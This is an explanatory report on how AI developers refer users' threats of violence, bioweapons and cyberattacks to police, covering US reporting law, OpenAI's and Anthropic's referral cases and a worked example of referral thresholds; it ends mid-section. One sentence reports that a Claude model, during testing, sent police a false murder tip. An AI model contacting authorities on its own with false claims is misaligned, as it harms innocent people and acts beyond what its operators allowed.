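# How AI developers report weapons and cyberattack threats to the authorities

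## Why child-abuse reports have a legal channel and weapons threats do not

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding agents sometimes find that a user appears to be planning an attack on people, working towards a biological weapon, or breaking into someone else's computers. The company can refuse to help, close the account, and report the case to the authorities. To report a case, it needs an escalation pathway, meaning the steps, people and contacts by which the case reaches them.

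In the United States, Congress has created most of a legal channel for reporting child sexual abuse. A company that learns of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, through its online system, the CyberTipline. NCMEC then passes the report to the police. Federal law places no comparable duty on companies to report a user who seems to be preparing violence, a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and it designates no comparable organisation to receive such reports, so developers decide for themselves what to report and to whom.

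### How a developer comes to hold a case

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company identifies and handles cases. Automated systems first analyse what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. When a system flags an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern over time, because an automated flag may miss what the user intended. The staff can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or pass it on for closer review. OpenAI bans users for serious enough breaches, and they can appeal. A ban can mean disabling the account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop new ones.

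Most cases end there, between the company and the user. Staff investigate the small number with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It wrote this referral threshold with violence in mind. Its rules also prohibit weapons development and the destruction of systems, but the post gives no separate threshold for a slower-moving case, such as a weapon that is still months from completion.

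### Referrals and legal requests

A referral is a report that a developer sends to an authority on its own initiative. This differs from answering a legal request, where an agency is already looking into a suspect or an account and asks the company for data.

Legal requests have settled rules. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), a US agency needs a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent to get account information, and a warrant or equivalent to get the content of conversations. The agency must identify the account, the records it wants and the period they cover, and OpenAI discloses only what the legal document specifies. The company tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when telling the user could endanger someone.

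The policy also allows emergency disclosure, in which the developer hands over user data without a court order because someone is in danger of death or serious injury. An agency requesting it must explain the emergency and why there is no time to obtain legal process. Emergency disclosure also matters for referrals, because a developer that volunteers a user's messages has no warrant to rely on.

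OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for user data, but these exclude referrals, the cases that OpenAI finds itself and takes to the police. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that governments made 224 requests for non-content data from July to December 2025, and that OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of them. It also disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and one of 10 emergency requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows 620 non-content requests, 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026.

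An agency that serves a warrant has already decided that the matter is its responsibility, but a developer making a referral has to find the right agency, decide how much to hand over, and hope that someone there reads it. The CyberTipline removes much of that work for child-abuse cases.

### How the CyberTipline works

The duty to report is in section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*. Congress enacted it in 2008, a decade after the CyberTipline began, and has amended it several times since.

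The reporting duty falls on "providers". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for these sections, that word covers electronic communication services, which roughly means services that let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Neither category mentions AI, but OpenAI still files large numbers of CyberTipline reports.

Under section 2258A, a provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has actual knowledge of facts that point to an apparent violation of certain federal laws. The listed offences cover child sexual abuse material (the statute uses the older term "child pornography"), the sex trafficking of minors, and the enticement of minors. If the facts suggest only that an offence involving child sexual abuse material may be planned or imminent, the provider may report but does not have to. Referrals about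 violence usually concern something that has not happened yet, so copying these rules for weapons would leave many of those reports optional.

The provider must give NCMEC its own contact details, including an individual whom NCMEC can reach, and make the report. What goes into the report is at the provider's "sole discretion". Congress listed the kinds of information that it may include:

- identifying details of the person involved, such as an email address or internet address
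- when and how the person uploaded, sent or received the material, or how the provider discovered it
- the person's location
- the images themselves
- the complete communication that contained them, with its attachments

A thin report can therefore satisfy the duty, even if it gives investigators little to work with.

NCMEC reviews the reports it receives and must make each one available to at least one law enforcement agency, which may be federal, state, local or foreign. Since December 2025, it must also include any supplemental data in the report, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*. NCMEC acts as a clearing house, receiving reports from many companies, sorting them and passing them to the right authority, so a company does not need to work out which police force covers a suspect's town. Under the statute, police who receive a report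 may share its contents only with listed recipients, including prosecutors, other officials who need it for enforcement, and the defendant in a resulting case.

The law also treats each completed child-abuse report as a request to preserve its contents for one year, along with reasonably accessible files that give context, in a secure place with limited staff access. The period was 90 days until the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, lengthened it. A weapons referral does not trigger a preservation request. Under OpenAI's request policy, an agency that wants the company to keep a user's data must ask, and a valid request preserves the data for 90 days, with one possible 90-day extension. OpenAI warns that without a request, it might not keep the records in the normal course of business.

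A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly active users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For any later failure, the maximum is $1 million for the larger providers and $850,000 for the smaller ones. Before the REPORT Act, the maximum was $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for any later one, regardless of the provider's size.

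Companies that report get legal protection. Section 2258B of the U.S. Code, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, bars civil claims and criminal charges that arise from a provider's reporting or preservation responsibilities. It covers directors, employees and agents as well as the company. It does not cover intentional misconduct, actual malice, reckless disregard of a substantial risk of physical injury, or acts done for a purpose unrelated to those responsibilities. An honest mistake in a report is still protected, which helps a reviewer who has to decide quickly whether to name a customer to the police.

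Section 2258A does not entitle a provider to learn whether an investigation or arrest followed its report. NCMEC may tell the provider which foreign agency received the report, and on what date, but only if the provider made the report at a foreign agency's request. Police may share report information with a provider if that helps the provider respond to legal process.

Section 2258A also does not require providers to monitor users, read communications or scan for abuse, and a law that did would face constitutional objections. A company that never searches may rarely learn of abuse that it must report, so the volume of reports depends heavily on voluntary detection. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and support for child-safety investigators.

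### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI sent 126,597 CyberTipline reports in January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. Reports rose 69% from the same months of 2025, when OpenAI sent 75,027 covering 74,559 pieces, according to its *Report on Child Safety Reporting*. The totals are not counts of offenders or separate cases, because OpenAI may file several reports on one user or image and also counts supplementary reports. The totals also don't show whether the rise came from more abuse, more users or better detection.

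There was no figure to compare with these numbers until 30 October 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not name the agencies or countries that received the referrals, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, report arrests or charges, or give an earlier quarter for comparison. The announcement concerned violence and included no separate count for biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the number of weapons referrals remains unpublished.

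The figures work out to about 21,000 CyberTipline reports and 70 referrals a month, or about 300 to one. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and a referral probably takes more work than a report on a single image. It is also poor evidence that OpenAI neglects violent threats, because much abuse material is illegal on its face, while a referral for violence requires a judgement about what a person is going to do.

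OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the first edition is due in early 2027. It will cover the second half of 2026, and further editions will follow every six months. However, Rijo noted that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

A case that OpenAI cited in support of its referrals shows how a report is passed on without a statutory channel. According to the press account that Rijo summarised, OpenAI gave the FBI information about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused the man of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the child. His lawyer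 denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies. The FBI's role was roughly that of NCMEC in abuse reports, but no comparable statute specifies when the FBI must forward a referral. The CyberTipline offers only a modest remedy for missing replies, because Congress listed the complete communication among the items a report may include but let the provider decide whether to include it.

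### The missing elements

The table sets out what US federal law provides when a developer wants to report a user.

| Element | Child sexual abuse | Violence | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes, on actual knowledge of an apparent offence | None | None | None |
| Named recipient | NCMEC | None | None | None |
| Standard form | CyberTipline, with a list of optional contents | None | None | None for a user; shared formats for technical data |
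| Protection from liability | Section 2258B | No dedicated shield | No dedicated shield | No dedicated shield |
| Feedback to the company | Narrow | None required | None required | None required |

Where the law names no recipient, a developer has to arrange its own point of contact, a named person or staffed desk at an authority that has agreed to receive its reports. For cyberattacks, existing practice partly fills this gap. Security teams have long exchanged indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as an internet address or a file signature that let defenders recognise an attack. These describe the attack, but a developer may also know which customer is behind it. It may know the target too, and victim notification, which means telling an organisation or person that an attacker has targeted or broken into their systems, is a separate task. Some states require developers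 to report a "critical safety incident", a defined category of serious AI event, but a suspicious user does not by itself count as one.

The gap probably exists partly because the evidence differs. An image of child abuse is illegal whatever its holder intends, and hash-matching can find known copies without anyone judging a motive. But most conversations about violence, disease or software flaws are lawful. A novelist may ask how a shooting unfolds. Biologists do dual-use research, which could serve medicine or defence but could also help make a weapon, and a hired security tester probes a network much as an intruder would. A reporting duty backed by fines of up to $1 million would give companies a strong reason to report such people just to be safe.

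The REPORT Act shows the limit of that argument. In 2024 Congress extended the CyberTipline duty to trafficking and enticement, which a company may have to recognise from what people write to each other, with no illegal image to match. To help with this harder judgement, the Act authorised NCMEC to issue guidelines on the signs providers should look for. Congress therefore imposed a duty even where the evidence can be ambiguous. But NCMEC already existed to take the extra reports and write the guidance, and Congress has given no organisation that job for weapons threats.

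## Deciding whether a case goes to the police

A developer needs a referral threshold, the test a case must meet before the company reports it to the authorities. For threats of violence, the test usually depends on how badly people could get hurt, whether the user means it and could do it, and how soon it might happen. Raising the threshold means fewer police visits to people who were joking, venting or writing fiction, but it also makes the company more likely not to report someone who goes on to kill.

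According to Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, investigators judge a threat by researching where the user lives, what they have posted on Yahoo and other platforms, and whether they appear to have the means to carry it out (*When chatbots are used to plan violence*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, said in the same article that a chatbot conversation is in some ways easier to judge than a search query because it contains much more information. However, a reviewer still sees little of the user's life outside the chat.

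A company can apply a reporting threshold only to users it has noticed. On 1 January 2025, a soldier named Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck packed with explosives outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the blast injured seven bystanders. An OpenAI investigator looked for his account only after police had named him, and found that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. OpenAI then set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator to alert staff to worrying activity among its roughly 800 million weekly users. In June 2025 the monitoring system flagged a user in Canada, and OpenAI had to decide whether to call the police.

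### Tumbler Ridge

The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some of them took her messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

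CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quoted a blog post that OpenAI published later in 2025, after it had banned Van Rootselaar's account. The post said only that OpenAI "may" refer a case to the police if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the risk had to be both credible and imminent, and that Van Rootselaar's activity had not met that test.

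On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the shooting.

OpenAI had banned the account that worried its staff, but she kept using ChatGPT through a second one. The company discovered this after the authorities released her name, as O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, acknowledged in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back had missed her.

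People still disagree about who made the decision in June 2025, though a court may settle the matter. Survivors and families who are suing OpenAI allege that its investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). He said that the head of global affairs took no part in the decision, and that the investigations and legal teams, which report to him, set the standards for referrals. The dispute is a reason for anyone building an escalation pathway to write down in advance who has the final say, and to record their reasons for declining a case.

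It's also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it, and CP24 reported that they had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. They might have treated a report from OpenAI as another sign of problems they already knew about. But as far as the public record shows, nobody before the attack knew about both her history with police and the violent scenarios OpenAI had seen.

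The attack came nearly eight months after OpenAI flagged the account. A reviewer could have believed that Van Rootselaar would eventually hurt someone and still have correctly concluded that no attack was imminent. A test that requires an imminent threat will tend to miss people who take a long time to act.

### What OpenAI changed

In the letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. She said the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in ChatGPT. She wrote that under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the account if the company discovered it today.

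The revision changed the evidence OpenAI expects. Suppose a user writes for days about shooting people at a school and mentions having a gun, but never gives a date. Reviewers can now refer the case if the rest of the conversation points to imminent violence. The risk must still be "imminent and credible", a phrase that OpenAI kept in the policy it published in April 2026. The new criteria may therefore still exclude a user who is openly planning an attack for next year.

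O'Leary wrote that mental-health, behavioural and law enforcement experts had helped OpenAI refine the criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were in use by then, OpenAI adopted them after it banned the account but before the shooting. She did not say whether anyone had reviewed earlier bans. A developer that lowers its threshold could reread the cases it recently declined to report, starting with those its staff had disagreed about. This would take far less work than monitoring hundreds of millions of users, and it might have led someone to look at this account again.

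Under the April policy, OpenAI applies the referral test last, after an automated flag, a review by trained staff and a deeper investigation against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. A mistake at any stage can end the process, so the experts never see a case that the first reviewer dismisses. OpenAI also replaced "may refer" with a statement that it notifies law enforcement when a case meets the test. It did not publish the structured criteria, so outsiders can't check O'Leary's claim about the June 2025 account.

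The test covers only harm to other people. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Reviewers may find it hard to separate self-harm cases from threats to others, since both Livelsberger and Van Rootselaar ended their attacks by killing themselves.

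In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that "an apology is necessary" (Fortune, 2026). In May, the Wall Street Journal described a wider disagreement inside the company. *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, Inshorts' summary of the Journal's findings, says that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and that some staff pushed at a meeting to alert the authorities more often while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

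At that pace, OpenAI would make between four and eight referrals in three months. Rijo, in an article on OpenAI's October disclosure, reported more than 200 for July to September 2026. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things. Better detection or more users could also explain part of the gap, and the company may now be referring cases to the police that it would once have closed with a ban.

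OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes one of the newer referrals. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to kill his ex-girlfriend, and police arrested him. According to the incident record, OpenAI's report plausibly prevented harm. The case involved a named victim and a detailed plan, so it would probably have met the old test as well, and we can learn little from it about the extra cases that the looser criteria bring in.

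### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, referred at least three users to the authorities between August and November 2026.

One Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man told a local news site that he had been joking. Police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September.

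The next case led to an arrest. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she allegedly wrote that it was the "last chance" and that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, company reviewers read them, and Anthropic reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The sheriff said she described using AI like a "diary". The charge carries up to 15 years in prison (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

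On 24 November, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, South Korea, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters because he was frustrated with Claude's answers. Anthropic immediately reported him to the FBI, which asked Korean police for help, and they traced him through his internet address. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reported that officers searched his apartment for explosives on 2 December while a tactical unit stood by, but found nothing. The man said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke, and police decided on the spot that he posed no danger. They were still reviewing whether he could face charges, since he had made the threat to a chatbot rather than posting it publicly. *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (New Vision, 2026), an AFP report, confirmed the visit with local police.

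The evidence in these cases varied in strength. The woman in Florida allegedly mentioned a target, a weapon and a time, so her messages might have met even a strict test for referral. The man in San Francisco named a target and a weapon, but the press accounts give no date. The man in South Korea named a building on another continent, and there was no reported sign that he could reach it or had explosives. If those accounts are complete, Anthropic does not require all three of a target, a weapon and a time before it refers a case.

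It's difficult to say what Anthropic requires before it reports a case to the police. Constantin quoted its privacy policy, which allows the company to share data with police where this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That passage doesn't mention imminence, but a separate support page on government requests, which Dellinger quoted, refers to an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death". Both passages describe when Anthropic may disclose users' data, but don't specify when it will.

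Brinsa objected that outsiders cannot see who decides whether to report a conversation, how fast they decide, what threshold they apply, or what happens to the conversations that fall below it. Brinsa did not argue that Anthropic should have stayed quiet in San Francisco or Florida. Two of the three users had also threatened Anthropic, and a company has good reason to report threats against its own staff. Brinsa noted that, days after the August messages, security guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said that an executive would be killed. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would respond the same way to a similar threat against someone else.

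If a developer publishes its exact threshold, people can word their messages to avoid meeting it. One compromise is to publish the general standard and the stages of review but keep the detailed criteria private, as OpenAI does. Anthropic could do the same without revealing much.

Anthropic's reviewers decided whether to report the Florida case to the police, and there is good reason to leave that decision to people. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reported that, during testing, a Claude model had sent the police a false tip about a murder.

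### The case for a high threshold, and the reply

Most people who write about violence to a chatbot will never hurt anyone. Marple's examples of people who trigger false alarms include fiction writers, people engaging in fantasy, and researchers who invent realistic threats to see how a chatbot handles them. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said in *The chatbot murder guide* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera) that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. He warned that a threshold set too low could catch a novelist working out a murder plot.

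A mistaken referral can do harm. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause them and their families. The search in Namyangju ended peacefully, but it involved a tactical unit and may still lead to charges. Critics raised a more serious danger when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users. Futurism described readers' fears that armed officers with little training in de-escalation would make a mental-health crisis worse, and noted that police had already killed a man whose delusions involved AI. It also asked how OpenAI would stop swatters, who could pose as someone else and type violent threats so that police raid that person's home.

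A low threshold may also change how people use chatbots. Some people treat a chatbot as a diary or a therapist, and they may stop confiding in it if they expect the police to read what they write. That would be a loss if the chatbot could have calmed them down or pointed them to help. People planning an attack can also switch to one of the many other chatbots available, as Wilkins (2026) noted about the Florida arrest in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. As far as the public evidence shows, neither effect has been measured, but both would make a low threshold less useful than it looks.

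More reports could also overwhelm law enforcement, according to Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate quoted in The Star's source article. He said officers can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

Marple replies that the police, not company employees, should determine which threats are credible. The Tumbler Ridge case supports his argument. OpenAI's staff argued over what a stranger's messages meant, whereas a Canadian officer could have looked up her name and found the earlier visits and the guns. Marple also argues that companies have a motive to stay quiet, since a referral can reveal how their product helped someone plan. He wants lawmakers to require companies to report suspicious activity, as banks must.

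Zadig disagreed about compulsory reports, warning that they could make companies agents of the government and turn their investigations into unconstitutional searches. But he accepted much of Marple's reasoning about voluntary reports. He said that a company that becomes aware of a threat has an ethical obligation to act, even if the user turns out not to have meant it, because its staff are "not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard".

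The privacy argument is strongest against scanning more conversations. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build surveillance systems would probably go too far, though she accepted that AI gives people information that could help them kill on a large scale. Once a company has flagged a conversation and its staff have read it, the user has already lost some privacy. The company then has to decide whether to keep the matter internal or involve authorities who can search, detain and charge people.

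Marple's position therefore depends on what the police do with a report. A company can reasonably refer many doubtful cases if an officer begins by checking records and making a phone call, but not if every report leads to armed officers at the door. Although the company doesn't control how the police respond, it can make an overreaction less likely by saying plainly how uncertain it is.

### How the numbers work

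Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. The figures in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning an attack. Suppose also that its automated detector flags 90% of the planners and 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 90 planners and about 10,000 harmless users, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be planning an attack.

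Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they report 80% of the planners and 2% of the harmless users to the police. The police receive reports on 72 planners and 200 harmless users. The review has raised the share of planners from under 1% to 26%, but almost three-quarters of the people reported are still harmless. The company has also missed 28 planners, 10 because the detector never flagged them and 18 because reviewers didn't report them.

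The table shows what happens when the developer changes its settings.

| Setting | Flagged (planners / others) | Share that reviewers pass on (planners / others) | Planners referred | Others referred | Correct referrals | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 / 10,000 | 80% / 2% | 72 | 200 | 26% | 28 |
| Stricter review | 90 / 10,000 | 50% / 0.2% | 45 | 20 | 69% | 55 |
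| Looser review | 90 / 10,000 | 90% / 10% | 81 | 1,000 | 7% | 19 |
| More sensitive detector | 95 / 100,000 | 80% / 2% | 76 | 2,000 | 4% | 24 |

Under the stricter review, most referrals are correct, but the company misses more than half of the planners. The starting point finds 27 more planners than the stricter review but also refers 180 more harmless people, or about seven for each extra planner. Loosening the review further finds only nine more planners and refers another 800 harmless people, or about 89 for each extra planner. The more sensitive detector is worse still, because it finds only four more planners, refers 1,800 more harmless people, and requires reviewers to read ten times as many conversations.

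Whether a looser threshold is worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the chance that a user is really planning an attack, *B* the good that comes from referring a planner, and *H* the harm of referring someone harmless. A referral does more good than harm on average when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If referring one planner does 99 times as much good as a mistaken referral does harm, the company should refer anyone with more than a 1% chance of being a planner. The looser review adds 809 cases, and nine of them (1.1%) are planners, so referring them is just justified. Only about 0.2% of the cases added by the more sensitive detector are planners, so the company should not refer those, even though 4% of all referrals under that setting are correct. A developer considering a lower threshold should therefore estimate the share of planners among the cases it would add,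 not among all referrals.

*B* depends on whether the police can act on the report. If they would stop only half of the planners they hear about, *B* is half as large, and the cut-off rises to about 2%. The looser review would then no longer be worthwhile. *B* is also larger for an attack that could kill thousands than for one that could injure a single person, so a developer can justify a lower cut-off for the deadlier attack.

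With better evidence, reviewers can make fewer false referrals without missing more planners. If they read more of the conversation and referred 1% of harmless users instead of 2%, the police would receive 100 false cases and the same 72 true ones. OpenAI reads flagged messages alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour for this purpose. The extra reading takes time, though, and exposes more of an innocent user's private messages to staff.

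Nobody knows how many planners there actually are. If the example had only 10, the same detector and reviewers would send the police about seven true cases and 200 false ones. With 1,000 planners, they would send 720 true cases and the same 200 false ones. At the same error rate, a service with 800 million users would wrongly flag about 80,000 of them.

If a developer records how strong each case looked when referred, and the police later tell it which ones were real, it can estimate how often it is right and adjust its threshold for referral. It would also need to check a sample of the cases it declined to refer, because police feedback on referrals doesn't cover people planning attacks whom it never reported.

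## What the law lets a developer disclose, and what a report should contain

Once reviewers decide that a case should go to the police, the developer needs a legal basis for handing over the user's messages. In the United States, the main law is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect messages that people leave with communications companies. The Act bans disclosure by default but lists exceptions under which a company "may" disclose. The exceptions for emergencies and suspected crimes do not require it to. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, concluded that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account, and would have broken no US law if the same events had happened in the United States. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, proposed rewording the Act to make it clearer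 that key exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it.

### The ban and its exceptions

Under section 2702 of title 18, which FindLaw reproduces in full, a company that offers the public a messaging, storage or data-processing service must not knowingly disclose to anyone the content of the communications it holds. It may give account records, such as a user's name, email address and login history, to anyone except a governmental entity.

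Four of the exceptions for content could apply to a referral. The table compares how well each fits a shooting planned for tomorrow and a weapon still months from completion.

| Exception | What it requires | Shooting tomorrow | Weapon months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A good-faith belief that danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | Fits well | Doubtful while there is time for a warrant |
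| Consent | The user's lawful consent | Depends on the terms of service | Depends on the terms of service |
| Provider's rights or property | Disclosure necessary to protect them | Only if the provider is a target | Rarely |
| Accidental discovery | Content that the company obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime | Weak if the company was looking for threats | Weak if the company was looking for weapons work |

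The good-faith standard in the emergency exception depends on what the company believed at the time, so a referral can be lawful even if the user turns out to have been writing a novel. A company that ignored obvious signs of fiction would find it harder to show that it honestly believed there was an emergency. Reviewers should therefore write down their reasons before they make a referral. The exception covers only communications "relating to the emergency", so a developer shouldn't send a user's whole history as a precaution.

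The exception does not contain the word "imminent", so OpenAI's referral threshold is narrower than the law on its face. But disclosure must be needed "without delay", which is harder to show when a threat develops slowly. If a user says he will attack a school in the morning, the police can't wait for a judge. Another user who has spent weeks working towards a biological weapon, but is still a long way from finishing, may be far more dangerous, but investigators probably have time to get a warrant. A developer that sent the FBI weeks of his messages would have to explain why it didn't wait for one.

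The developer could reply that the police cannot seek a warrant in a case they don't know about. It could also point out that a project may become urgent long before the weapon is ready, for instance when the user is about to acquire something investigators would struggle to recover. The case for emergency disclosure is much stronger then than after the first suspicious questions.

Before then, the developer could describe its concern to an agency without quoting messages or identifying anyone, and give the agency a case number to cite in a warrant application. But a description that vague may not persuade a judge. A lawyer should also check the wording first, because the ban on giving records to the government extends to "other information pertaining to" a subscriber.

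Cyberattacks usually threaten data or money, so they seldom meet the emergency test either, although Congress has legislated separately on sharing indicators of compromise.

The Act also affects who could receive reports. Congress wrote an exception that lets companies send content to NCMEC with their child-abuse reports. A private clearing house for weapons threats would have no such exception. Developers could give it account records but, in most cases, not the messages that had worried them.

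Every year, the Attorney General must tell two congressional committees the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received emergency disclosures of content. The report must also summarise the basis for disclosure where the department closed the investigation without charges. These figures should include referrals to the FBI, which is part of the department, but they combine them with disclosures made in response to police requests and omit anything sent only to local police.

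### Consent through the terms of service

A developer can disclose a user's data without an emergency if the user has consented. Developers put disclosure clauses in their privacy policies and could argue that anyone who signs up has agreed to them. OpenAI (2026), in its policy for South Korea, reserves the right to share personal data, including information about how people use its services, with government authorities and "industry peers". But it promises to do so "in compliance with the law", so a user who accepts the clause has not clearly agreed to a disclosure that the Stored Communications Act would otherwise forbid.

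In 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled that social media users had lawfully consented to the disclosure of posts they had set to public, according to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*. Consent is harder to establish for private chats, because the user has not made the messages public.

Under the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic may share data if it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary for certain purposes. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already allowed disclosure that the company considered necessary to protect the "health and safety" of the user or anyone else. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, objected to the July policy but overstated the change by claiming in its title that good faith had replaced a warrant. A privacy policy also cannot override the Act, so Anthropic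 still needs a statutory exception wherever the Act applies.

Consent is more complicated for business accounts. The July changes cover only consumer plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, and an employee who uses Claude through an employer may never have accepted the consumer policy. For storage and processing services, the Act also accepts the consent of the subscriber, who might be the employer. Given these doubts, a developer would be unwise to rely on consent alone.

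### Whether the Act covers chatbots

It is uncertain whether the Act applies to chatbots. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision that directly settles whether a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication. It expected courts to rule that such conversations are protected, because a chatbot service both transmits and stores messages.

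In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) made a similar argument from older cases about websites. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though there is only a computer at the other end. They have also treated search queries as content. On that reasoning, the Act protects both a user's prompts and the chatbot's replies. Pfefferkorn added that a federal agent had cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, but cautioned that the agent may have reused a template.

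The strongest authority on the other side is a 2024 ruling in a murder case in which the defendant subpoenaed social media records. The California Court of Appeal held that the Act does not cover Meta and Snap because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. Many AI developers train models on consumer conversations, so a court could apply the same reasoning to them. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) argued that the ruling upset a decades-long understanding of the law. In September 2024, the California Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling. The law firm GMSR's page on the case, *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, listed it as fully briefed from January 2025 but recorded no decision.

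If other courts adopted the California reasoning, a developer could refer a slow-moving weapons case without needing an exception in the Act. But its users would also lose the Act's protection against disclosure to anyone else. Until the courts settle the matter, a developer does best to assume that the Act applies, because a referral that fits one of the exceptions complies with the Act under either view.

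What the government can take without a warrant is a separate constitutional question. As of May 2026, federal courts had apparently not decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

### Emergency requests from the police

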